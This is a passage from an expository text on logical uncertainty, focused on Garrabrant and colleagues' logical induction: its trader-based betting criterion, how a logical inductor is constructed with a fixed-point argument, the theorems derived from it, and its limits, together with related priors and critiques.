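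You can compute the probabilities to any accuracy you choose and know when you have reached it, which isn't possible with Demski's prior. As proofs arrive, the probabilities converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. The limit is coherent if those sentences include every theorem.

Eisenstat's prior achieves this partly by requiring you to know every consequence that a truth table could reveal, however large the table. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, objects that people are plainly uncertain about long formulas that a truth table could settle. Garber's reasoner had the same problem. The limits on A's probability also prevent you from becoming nearly certain of an unproved law, however many instances you see, so Eisenstat's prior lacks the same property, of the four, that Demski's lacks.

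Eisenstat's prior also gives probability 0 to infinite lists of sentences, so you can't accept everything a reliable machine will ever print. The modified Demski prior lets you do this. Appel thinks you can't both accept all of a machine's output and know in advance how long an estimate will take, because the machine might print the sentence A after any deadline you set.

Appel proposes drawing programs that accept or reject a series of sentences within a time limit. One such program might reject any series that contradicts what a certain machine has printed. Programs that keep accepting the true theorems stay in use, so you could learn to trust the machine without assigning positive probability to its whole output. Appel offers only informal arguments that this works, and he also found a problem with it. A program may accept a series of sentences and then reject both A and not-A as the next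 one, so you have to drop the program even if you wanted to use it forever.

A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a later presentation of Eisenstat's result, still calls logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty. Logical induction also resists this kind of steering, but its probabilities aren't exactly Bayesian.

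## How does logical induction set a probability before the answer is known?

Logical induction starts from bets, whereas the priors over theories start from weights and derive the probability of each sentence from them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which it must buy and sell. They require that no betting strategy that can be computed quickly can make unlimited money at limited risk. Their algorithm meets this requirement by working out each day what the betting strategies are about to do.

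### Proofs, prices and traders

Each day, a program called a deductive process gives the reasoner a finite set of proved sentences, and it never retracts any of them. In the standard example, the set for day n, called Dₙ, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example could be a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner should assign good probabilities to sentences long before the deductive process releases them.

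The probability of a sentence is the price, in dollars, of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner writes down its probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues picture as a new column in a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence. They want the beliefs written down to separate what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

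A trader is a program that writes an order each day, in time polynomial in the day number. The order specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including today's. This function must be continuous, so a small change in a price makes only a small change in the order. A trader that sells a share receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner sets the prices and must accept every order at those prices.

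For example, a trader could buy the cheaper of the sentences A and "not not A" and sell the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference. If A costs $0.50 and "not not A" costs $0.80, it buys 0.3 shares of A for $0.15 and sells 0.3 shares of "not not A" for $0.24. The payoffs cancel whether or not A is true, so the trader keeps $0.09.

### What counts as exploitation

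Most of a trader's shares are usually in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so you can't measure its success by its cash alone. Garrabrant and colleagues instead calculate what its holdings would be worth in different worlds. A world marks every sentence true or false. It is open on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the truth-table rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many open worlds are logically impossible. For example, a remote digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 in some open world until the deductive process rules that out. Pettigrew similarly proposed counting every world that the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out.

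This accounting treats every truth-table consequence as known, as Garber did for his reasoner, but prices don't have to reflect those consequences immediately. For example, a share in a long tautology might cost $0.60 today, before the reasoner has identified it as a tautology, but a trader who buys the share holds something worth $1 in every open world.

A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds open on each day. Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof comes out on day 10. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some open worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all open worlds. By day 100, the trader has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and its profit continues to grow by $0.50 a day.

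A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is. A trader spends $5 to buy 10 shares of A at $0.20 and 10 shares of B at $0.30. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. A trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the reasoner.

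Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the trades that a trader makes on successive days, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of the first n trades in world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is open on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion for a given deductive process if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Any computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

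### How this differs from a Dutch book

Under de Finetti's definition, the bookie who had already calculated the digit of pi made a Dutch book with a single $50 win. The logical induction criterion allows a loss like this because it is finite. A trader can win any finite amount from a logical inductor, but can't keep winning without limit while risking only a limited amount.

The criterion also restricts the bookies to traders that can write their orders in polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a less capable reasoner that could run faster.

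Hacking's weaker betting argument excused a reasoner who overlooked an obvious conflict, as Eells objected. In logical induction, the reasoner loses this excuse because traders may find conflicts it has missed. If a quick program can keep profiting from one, the reasoner eventually has to correct it.

The criterion is stricter than the classical condition in one respect. A Dutch book must make money in every world, but a trader counts as exploiting the market even if its gains are unlimited in only some open worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them.

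*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* traces the criterion to the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti and to later ones by Paul Teller and David Lewis. It presents logical inductors as designed only to be computable and to resist exploitation. Their other good properties are proved from the criterion.

### Selling a sentence and its negation

Suppose A and "not A" are both priced at $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any open world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20. If it repeats this every day at the same prices, it has $20 after 100 days without having risked anything.

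A logical inductor therefore can't keep these prices forever, but it could keep them for a million days, since it would lose only $200,000 to this trader. It can also correct the mistake gradually, if it does so fast enough. If the two prices add up to 1 + 1/n² on day n, the trader's total gain never exceeds about $1.64. If they add up to 1 + 1/n, the gain is only about $14 after a million days, but it grows without limit, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

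This trader would lose money if the prices started adding up to less than 1. A more careful trader sells a number of shares of each sentence equal to the excess over 1, and none if there is no excess. When both prices are 0.6, it sells 0.2 shares of each sentence and gains $0.04. It never loses money, but it profits more slowly as the total approaches 1.

### Waiting for proofs

Suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this as a general law. You can prove each instance, "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n", by running the program, but this takes a very long time. Suppose also that on day n the reasoner gives the nth instance probability 0.7, and its proof appears on day 2^n.

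Every share costs $0.70 and will eventually be worth $1, but a trader that buys one every day doesn't exploit the reasoner, because its possible losses grow without limit. By day 1,024 it has bought 1,024 shares and made $3 on the ten instances that have been proved. In some worlds not yet ruled out, the other 1,014 instances are all false, and the trader has lost $709.80 on them.

To exploit the reasoner, the trader has to limit the number of unsettled shares it holds. Suppose it starts with $0.70, buys one share, waits for the proof, and only then buys the next. It can never be more than $0.70 down. Its profit depends on how long the proofs take:

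| Day on which the proof of instance n comes out | Days on which the trader buys | Profit by day 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n + 10 | 1, 11, 21, 31, … | about $30,000 |
| 2n | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | $5.70 |
| 2^n | 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 | $1.20 |

In all three cases the profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor can't price these instances at 0.7 forever. But in the last case the trader has to wait until day 2^65,536 for its next $0.30. The gaps between the predictions counted by EvOp, the forecasting algorithm for delayed answers, are just as long.

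Reinvesting the profits doesn't help much. If the trader always spends everything it has, its money grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, with each proof. Four proofs turn $0.70 into about $2.92, but reinvesting doesn't make the fifth proof arrive any sooner.

The trader also has to detect when a sentence has been proved, but the deductive process may be too slow for the trader to run in full. Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader rerun the process each day for as many steps as its time limit allows, and treat a sentence as unsettled until this check finds the answer. The trader may therefore detect a proof late, which delays its next purchase but doesn't increase its risk.

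### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by starting with a single trader and showing how to set prices so that the trader gains almost nothing. The reasoner can do this because it can read the trader's order for the day before choosing the prices.

Suppose that two traders are interested in a sentence, and p is its price. The first orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 0.9 and sells above. The second orders 3 × (0.5 − p) shares. Treat them as one trader by adding their orders:

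(0.9 − p) + 3 × (0.5 − p) = 2.4 − 4p

The total is zero when p is 0.6. At this price, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3 shares. One of them will profit at the other's expense, but the reasoner will lose nothing. So 0.6 becomes the probability of the sentence, although neither the reasoner nor the traders know whether it is true.

The price is an average of the two traders' estimates, weighted by how strongly each bets. Suppose that proofs of similar sentences later make the first trader richer and the second poorer, so that the first trader's orders triple and the second's shrink to a third. At price p, their total order for a new sentence is then 3.2 − 4p, which is zero at 0.8, so the price is 0.8.

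With many sentences, the order for each one can depend on the prices of all the others, so you can't solve for one price at a time. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that a continuous rule for moving the points of a cube, without taking any of them outside it, leaves at least one point where it is. Each point here is a list of prices between 0 and 1. The rule adds to each price the number of shares that the trader would order, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. At the point that doesn't move, one of the following holds for each sentence:

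- The trader orders no shares.
- The price is 1 and the trader buys, so it pays $1 for something that can't be worth more.
- The price is 0 and the trader sells, so it receives nothing for a share on which it might owe $1.

The trader therefore can't gain in any world, including the logically impossible ones.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but you can't always find them by applying the rule repeatedly. In the example with two traders, a starting price of 0.5 moves to 0.9, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The exact prices may also be irrational, so the reasoner can't write them as fractions. On day n, the algorithm therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list of prices at which the day's trade gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the sentences in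 the order matter. The trader's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

### Why the orders have to be continuous

The argument fails if an order can change abruptly with the price. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below $0.60 and sells one share otherwise. When it buys, it gains more than $0.40 in worlds where the sentence is true. When it sells, it gains at least $0.60 in worlds where the sentence is false, so no price keeps its possible gain close to zero.

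Any method of setting prices would have this weakness, because some sentences depend on their own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that is true if and only if its price is below $0.50. A trader that buys below this price and sells otherwise is always right. At $0.49, it buys a share of a true sentence and gains $0.51. At $0.50, it sells a share of a false one and gains $0.50. If there is a sentence like this for each day, and the trader waits for each one to be proved or disproved before trading again, it exploits any sequence of prices.

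A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy a full share at $0.49 or below, sell a full share at $0.51 or above, and change its order steadily in between, making no trade at $0.50. In effect, continuity limits how precisely traders can respond to prices, so the reasoner can choose a price too close to the threshold for them to reliably distinguish which side it is on.

The same example shows why a logical inductor has to be slower than its traders. Suppose a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time. A trader could then calculate today's price in advance and write a fixed order to buy or sell one share. A fixed order is continuous because it doesn't respond to the price. The trader would again gain at least $0.50 on every such sentence. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works in much the same way, since it also relies on computing the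 prediction in time to use it against the predictor.

### One trader that stands for all of them

The fixed-point step defeats one trader, but the criterion concerns infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine them all into one.

*Logical Induction* first lists the polynomial-time traders. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the paper lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. Each day, the program in each pair runs for at most the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If it hasn't written a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in this list.

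Some traders on the list could lose enough to cancel out the gains of the good ones, so the construction gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1, and in one open world it has already lost $0.60 and could lose another $0.70 on today's order. The construction reduces the order to 4/7 of its size, so that the total loss in that world is exactly $1. Once the original strategy would have exceeded the budget, as it would here, the trader makes no more trades.

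A $1 budget could also stop a good trader that needs more than that to get started. But a trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to affect it. Nobody knows in advance which budget that is, so the construction includes each trader once with a budget of $1, once with $2, and so on.

The combined trader adds up all these orders, weighting the order from the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^−(k+b). The kth trader joins on day k, so the number of traders is finite each day. Budgets above a certain size have no effect on that day's orders, so a program can calculate the total. The traders' weighted losses can't total more than $2.

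On day n, the algorithm prepares the combined order and then sets prices at which that order gains at most 2^−n dollars. If any single trader made unlimited gains, the combined trader would get a fixed fraction of them and lose at most $2 on the other traders' trades, so its gains would also be unlimited. But the daily limits keep its total gains below $1, so no trader on the list can exploit these prices, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

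The proof also limits how much a particular trader can win. If X is the net worth of trader k with budget b in some open world, counted from the day it joined, then

2^−(k+b) × X − 2 < 1, and so X < 3 × 2^(k+b)

For example, the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $1 can never be more than $6,144 ahead. If this is the trader that waits for proofs, and it gains $0.30 on each purchase at a price of 0.7, it can complete at most 20,479 purchases. When proofs take 10 days, the mistake can last at most about 205,000 days. When the proof of instance n takes until day 2^n, the limit is too remote to give any practical assurance.

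The actual prices might improve much sooner, because other traders may be further up the list or have better strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that made their proofs easy, and they point out that cleverer ones could profit faster. But no trader can safely collect its winnings until something rules out the worlds in which it loses.

### Traders compared with hypotheses

The weights 2^−(k+b) play a similar role to program weights in the universal prior, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Both methods start with a long list of candidates, give earlier ones more weight, and then let each candidate's results determine its influence.

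Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, which has to give a probability for every observation, a trader can bet on one pattern and make no trades on anything else. The trader that sells A and "not A" contributes only the rule that their prices shouldn't add up to more than 1, and doesn't bet on which is true. Another trader might bet only that a certain program never returns a 3, and a third might bet only on how often the digits of pi are 7.

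This changes what happens in Garrabrant's example, where a hypothesis gains weight by predicting hard bits well and loses it by predicting easy bits badly. In a market, a trader that uses only the pattern in the easy bits can bet against each bad prediction, and it loses nothing by not betting on the hard bits.

The market is harder to interpret than a Bayesian mixture. With Bayes' rule, you can trace a change in probability to the evidence and the likelihoods. In a logical inductor, a price changes because traders have gained or lost money, new traders have joined, or the search has settled on a different list of prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that this way of updating beliefs is not very transparent, and leaves open whether a more principled account exists of how individual probabilities should change.

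### Earlier betting games

The main ideas of logical induction have forerunners, including the game-theoretic probability of Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk. In their framework, a bettor plays against a forecaster and can't lose more than a fixed starting capital. A law of probability holds if the bettor has a strategy that would make it infinitely rich whenever the law failed. Logical induction likewise defines exploitation as making unlimited gains with limited losses.

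In 2005, Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer turned this into a method called defensive forecasting. The bettor announces how much it would bet at each possible forecast, as a continuous function. The forecaster then picks a forecast at which the bet is zero. If there is none, the bettor is either betting on the event at every forecast or betting against it at every forecast, and the forecaster answers 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. This choice of forecast is the fixed-point step for a single sentence. You can design the bettor to profit from a particular kind of error, such as events happening more often than predicted, and the forecasts will avoid that error.

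Garrabrant and colleagues credit Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant's group sees logical induction as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. In the basic defensive forecasting game, the outcome arrives after each forecast and settles the bet. A bet on a mathematical sentence may stay open for an enormous time or forever, so logical induction values it in all the worlds that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

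## What does logical induction guarantee about uncomputed facts, and what does it leave out?

The logical induction criterion only rules out unlimited profits for fast traders, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from it. Most of the proofs show that if the prices had a flaw that never went away, a particular fast trader would make unlimited profits from it, so the flaw must eventually disappear.

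The theorems about uncomputed facts mostly concern the price, on day n, of the nth sentence in an infinite list. The list must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Writing down a sentence is usually much easier than finding out whether it is true. For example, you can write "this program returns 0 on input n" in one line, even if the program runs for longer than the age of the universe.

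### Theorems whose proofs are far away

The simplest of these results is provability induction. If every sentence on an efficiently computable list is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 1. If the axioms refute every sentence on the list, that price converges to 0.

The proof uses the patient trader that waits for each proof before buying its next share. If the price kept falling below some fixed level under 1, this trader would make unlimited profits, however long the proofs took. If the nth proof appears on day 2^n, the inductor becomes confident before the proof appears, and its lead grows with n.

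Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a list to the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and compare the inductor to his colleague G. H. Hardy. Once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he had reason to trust new ones that he could not yet prove.

Looking at the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences of an efficiently computable list each form an efficiently computable list, so the theorem also applies if the inductor assigns probabilities to two new sentences every day. It also applies to sentence n² on day n.

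A similar theorem shows that the prices come to satisfy any linear inequality that holds between the sentences' truth values, provided that a fast program can list the inequalities. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about 3, even if the inductor can't determine which three are true. Logical inductors therefore satisfy the earlier condition of inductive coherence.

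### Using tomorrow's price today

Preemptive learning applies to any efficiently computable list, whether or not the sentences are theorems:

lim inf of Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf of the highest price of φₙ from day n onwards

Here Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth sentence on day n. The lim inf of a sequence is the largest number L such that the sequence eventually stays above every number less than L.

For example, suppose that every late sentence on the list will reach a price of at least 0.60. The theorem then implies that the price on day n can't keep falling to 0.50. If it did, a trader could buy a share for $0.50 and sell it when the price reached $0.60, making 10 cents each time without waiting for a proof. A matching theorem covers prices that will fall.

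If more computation would always lead an inductor to price sentences by a certain pattern, it eventually uses that pattern as soon as each sentence comes up. This property, called preemptive learning, only brings current prices close to later ones. If the inductor will hold its price for a claim about a remote digit of pi at 0.10 for a long time, preemptive learning implies that the price will start near 0.10, but doesn't explain why it should settle there.

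### Why a remote digit gets 1/10

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies concerns efficiently computable lists of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute. Such a list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences converges to p in every infinite selection that a polynomial-time rule can make from it. The rules may depend continuously on the inductor's own prices, and they may give sentences fractional weights. If the list is pseudorandom in this sense, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

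Suppose the sentences state that certain remote digits of pi are 7s, and the price repeatedly falls to $0.06 or less. A trader buys whenever this happens but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Its purchases are a selection of the kind the definition covers, so about a tenth of the sentences it buys are true. After buying 1,000 shares, it has paid at most $60 for holdings worth about $100. If the price were too high instead, a similar trader would sell. Provability induction is the special case with frequency 1, because any selection from a list of theorems contains only theorems.

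In the detailed example in Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7" for large n, where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. Summaries usually use the nth digit instead, but a trader on day n has time polynomial in n, which is enough to calculate that digit by known methods, so the price should approach 1 or 0.

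The inductor, like the traders, must be unable to compute the digits in time. An inductor does far more computation each day than any one of its traders. If it had already computed the digits, a rule that selected high-priced sentences would find the 7s, and the list would not be pseudorandom. Whether a list counts as pseudorandom therefore depends partly on the inductor, whereas for irreducible patterns, the condition used with the Benford test, the time limit on the selecting programs was fixed in advance. The figure of 1/10 also rests on the unproved assumption that no such rule can predict these digits.

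A stronger version of the theorem covers sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, like the coin predictions that caused problems for average regret. Suppose all the sentences in a block state that the same remote digit is even. The fraction of true sentences never settles, so the basic definition doesn't apply. The stronger version uses only selections that put limited weight on new sentences while earlier answers are outstanding. If the digits are unpredictable by this test, the price converges to 1/2. The inductor will still look badly calibrated at times. If the digit for the tenth block is even, a billion sentences in a row are true, and at least 90% of all the sentences so far were true despite prices near 1/2.

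### Removing a bias

The inductor's bias on a selection of sentences converges to 0, without any assumption of randomness, if a polynomial-time program can work out the answer to each selected sentence before the next one comes up. The bias is the average of the price minus the truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. This theorem on unbiasedness from feedback also requires that the sentences again come from an efficiently computable list and that the axioms settle each of them.

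A trader that reinvests its money shows why. Suppose each selected sentence is priced at $0.30, but 40% of the sentences are true. The trader starts with $1 and each time buys a tenth of a share for every dollar it has. Its money grows by 7% if the sentence is true and shrinks by 3% if it is false. After 1,000 sentences, it has more than $6,500, and it could never have lost more than its original dollar. The trader needs the earlier answers to calculate how much money it has, and therefore how much to buy.

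For cases where answers don't arrive in time, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the bias returns close to 0 infinitely often. Between those returns, the bias can be large, as in the example with the blocks.

### Programs that may never stop

A logical inductor can assign good probabilities to many statements about halting, even though no program can decide in every case whether another program will halt. If a fast program lists other programs that all halt, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth one halts converges to 1, however long those programs run. If the fast program instead lists programs that the axioms prove never halt, the probability converges to 0. Both results follow from provability induction, which covers the first case because running a program until it halts proves that it halts.

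Programs that never halt are harder to handle when the axioms can't prove that they never halt. Let f be any computable function, such as 2^n or the Ackermann function. If none of the programs on an efficiently computable list halts, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps converges to 0. Running the nth program for f(n) steps would refute the claim that it halts in that time, so provability induction applies again.

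But the inductor never becomes certain that such a program runs forever. A sentence that the axioms don't refute can't have a limiting price of 0. If its price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share once the price was below 50 cents, another once it was below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but own more and more shares, and in some world that no proof ever rules out, all of them would be worth $1 each.

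These theorems help with the unfinished programs that cause problems for time-limited versions of Solomonoff induction. An inductor can't always tell whether such a program is slow or has stopped printing for good. But given a list of programs that have all stopped printing, it will eventually assign a low probability to their printing another bit within any computable deadline.

### Predicting observations with a logical inductor

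A logical inductor can also predict data. You add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each of which can be true or false, without any axioms about them. Let b₁ mean that the first bit of data is 1, b₂ that the second is 1, and so on. The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Let P∞(x) be the limit that the price of the sentence for string x approaches over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every string x,

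P∞(x) > C × M(x)

where M is the universal prior. So the limiting probabilities dominate the universal prior, and their total loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1/C) bits greater.

One way to see why is to imagine that some strings had limiting prices that were ever smaller fractions of M. A trader could spend 50 cents on a string priced at less than half of M, 25 cents on one priced at less than a quarter of M, and so on. It can recognise these bargains because a program can compute rising lower bounds on M. It spends at most $1 in total, but the possible value of its shares has no limit. Either infinitely many of the strings continue one another, so its bets on them could all win together, or the strings become so improbable that a few cents buy a huge number of shares.

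The dominance is strict, because no constant multiple of M is always at least as large as P∞. If a program can list a set of sentences that is consistent with the axioms, P∞ gives positive probability to all of them being true together. This is why P∞, unlike the universal prior, gives positive probability to the set of consistent completions of Peano arithmetic.

On day n, however, you have only that day's prices, not P∞. A program can compute these prices, so Putnam's argument applies to them. It yields a computable sequence that the daily predictions never learn, although P∞, which dominates the universal prior, has a finite total loss on it.

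The daily prices may not form sensible conditional probabilities. To predict the next bit, you divide the price of "the data so far, followed by a 1" by the price of "the data so far". Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sentence has a price of 0.01 on day 17, while its conjunction with another sentence has a price of 0.12. Dividing these gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, so their definition caps it at 100%. With this cap, they prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. But this result, too, only constrains long-run behavior.

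Even in the limit, dominance constrains predictions only loosely. A constant C of 2^−1000 would allow 1,000 extra bits of loss. Two predictors can also dominate each other and still disagree forever on some sequences, as Sterkenburg notes for universal priors.

Vanessa Kosoy considers it misleading to distinguish the two methods by calling Solomonoff induction uncomputable and logical induction computable. Solomonoff induction has computable versions, which limit the programs' resources, and logical induction has uncomputable versions, which remove the limit on the traders. Her view seems right, since both P∞ and Solomonoff's predictions are limits of computable guesses and neither is computable. The more important difference is that Solomonoff induction uses hypotheses and logical induction uses traders.

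### Any one price can be wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion. For example, a logical inductor with all its prices on day 23 set to 0 is still a logical inductor. This is because traders can gain only a finite amount from a finite number of mistakes. The theorems therefore give no assurance about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

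"Logical Induction" notes that each sentence belongs to many lists. For example, "the program returns 17 on input 32" belongs both to the list "the program returns 17 on input n" and to the list "the program returns n on input 32". If the inductor has learned the patterns in these lists early enough, its price for the sentence should fit all of them. This is a good reason to expect a sensible price, but it isn't a guarantee, because the inductor may have to price the sentence before it has learned any of the patterns.

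Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers programs that read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that when no proof is available yet, a logical inductor could supply a probability that the opponent will cooperate and update it as proofs come in. The theorems limit how wrong these probabilities can be over a long series of opponents, but they don't help a program decide how far to trust the probability for its next opponent.

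### How long you have to wait

The theorems don't specify when the guaranteed properties begin to hold, and some delay is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1.

The proof shows that such a program would let you decide whether any given sentence is provable. You would search for a proof of the sentence and, in parallel, for a day on which its price falls below the program's lower bound for a theorem. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. You would therefore always get the right answer, but no program can decide provability for all sentences of arithmetic, so no such program exists.

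So the lack of a general rate isn't a defect of one particular algorithm, and it doesn't rule out useful bounds for restricted lists, especially ones whose answers arrive promptly. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence open. The uncomputable universal prior does better here, because the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov cite limits its total error on any computable sequence.

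The running time is also a serious problem. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal" and don't calculate it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The search for prices alone can be infeasible. If the traders' orders mention 100 sentences and you try prices in steps of one millionth, there are about 10^600 possible lists of prices.

"Logical Induction" argues that its algorithm isn't meant for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction either, but its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. The paper suggests simplifying logical induction in a similar way, by limiting the subject area, using traders that run in constant or linear time, and finding nearly stable prices with standard approximation methods. When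 the paper was written, nobody had tested whether such a system would learn logical patterns well. The general theorems wouldn't settle this, since they assume the full set of polynomial-time traders.

### Choosing what to think about

Even with a fast computer, the only way to improve a logical inductor's estimate for a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is to keep running the algorithm while it improves its probabilities for everything. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it has no obvious mechanism for directing its reasoning. They suggest that a separate program could allocate the computing time, using a partly trained inductor to identify which other sentences are relevant, but they call this speculative.

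The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, thought it had thereby left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, how mathematicians come to have reasonable degrees of belief in conjectures. He emphasised analogy. According to the mathematician John Morgan, whom Corfield quotes, experts had no consensus about the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it convinced experts that both were true.

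Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn from analogies in one sense. If a fast program lists pairs of sentences, one about each of two kinds of mathematical object, and the sentences in each pair are usually both true or both false, the inductor will eventually use this correlation. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching, efficiently computable lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have some procedure for making good creative guesses, a polynomial-time program could presumably carry it out and trade on the results. The inductor's probabilities would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

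This is a reasonable answer to the charge that logical induction ignores mathematical insight. The criterion requires the inductor to keep up with any good guesser whose method is fast enough. But it doesn't describe how the guesser works, and the inductor finds such methods only by going through all possible traders. Also, the Poincaré conjecture was a single question, so a trader that is right about it makes only a finite profit.

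### General laws and false suppositions

Logical inductors do not satisfy Gaifman's condition, which would make a reasoner certain of a general law if it is certain of all its instances. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is an example. For any computable function f, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer converges to 1. But the axioms neither prove nor refute the general statement, so its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this limit may not be high.

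They regard this openness as useful because you can add any consistent axiom later and still have a logical inductor. By the Sawin–Demski result, any coherent, limit-computable assignment that became certain of every true law of this type would give probability 0 to some other true sentences. Logical induction avoids that error by remaining permanently uncertain about some true laws, although it can be nearly certain of any particular consequence you could check.

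How to reason from suppositions that turn out to be impossible is another open problem. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. The later proof showed that the supposition contradicts the axioms, so anything follows from it. An inductor might assign reasonable probabilities conditional on such a supposition before it is disproved, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this, because the supposition's limiting probability is 0.

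### Is a guarantee about the long run enough?

Garrabrant and colleagues present their work as a partial solution and a "first step" towards models of reasoners with limited time for deduction. An asymptotic criterion is useful at this stage because it can exclude methods that never correct a mistake, like the Solomonoff-inspired algorithm in Garrabrant's 2015 example. Unlike earlier methods, logical induction both rules out such errors for pseudorandom lists and keeps prices consistent with logical relations.

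The logical induction criterion is less useful for assessing a method that someone has actually run. Sterkenburg's objection to the universal prior as a gold standard has a counterpart here. Any finite record of prices, however absurd, can be continued with the later prices of a logical inductor, and the whole sequence will still satisfy the criterion. So if someone assigns probability 0.9 to a remote digit of pi being a 7, you can't use the criterion to show that they made a mistake.

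## Can a single estimate be judged at the time it is made?

Logical induction's long-run guarantees can't show that 0.9 is the wrong probability that a remote digit of pi is a 7. Learning the digit wouldn't settle whether the estimate was sensible either, since a bet based on a sensible estimate can lose.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives an example. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend with no special gift for arithmetic offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. You can quickly check that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to

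0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.22

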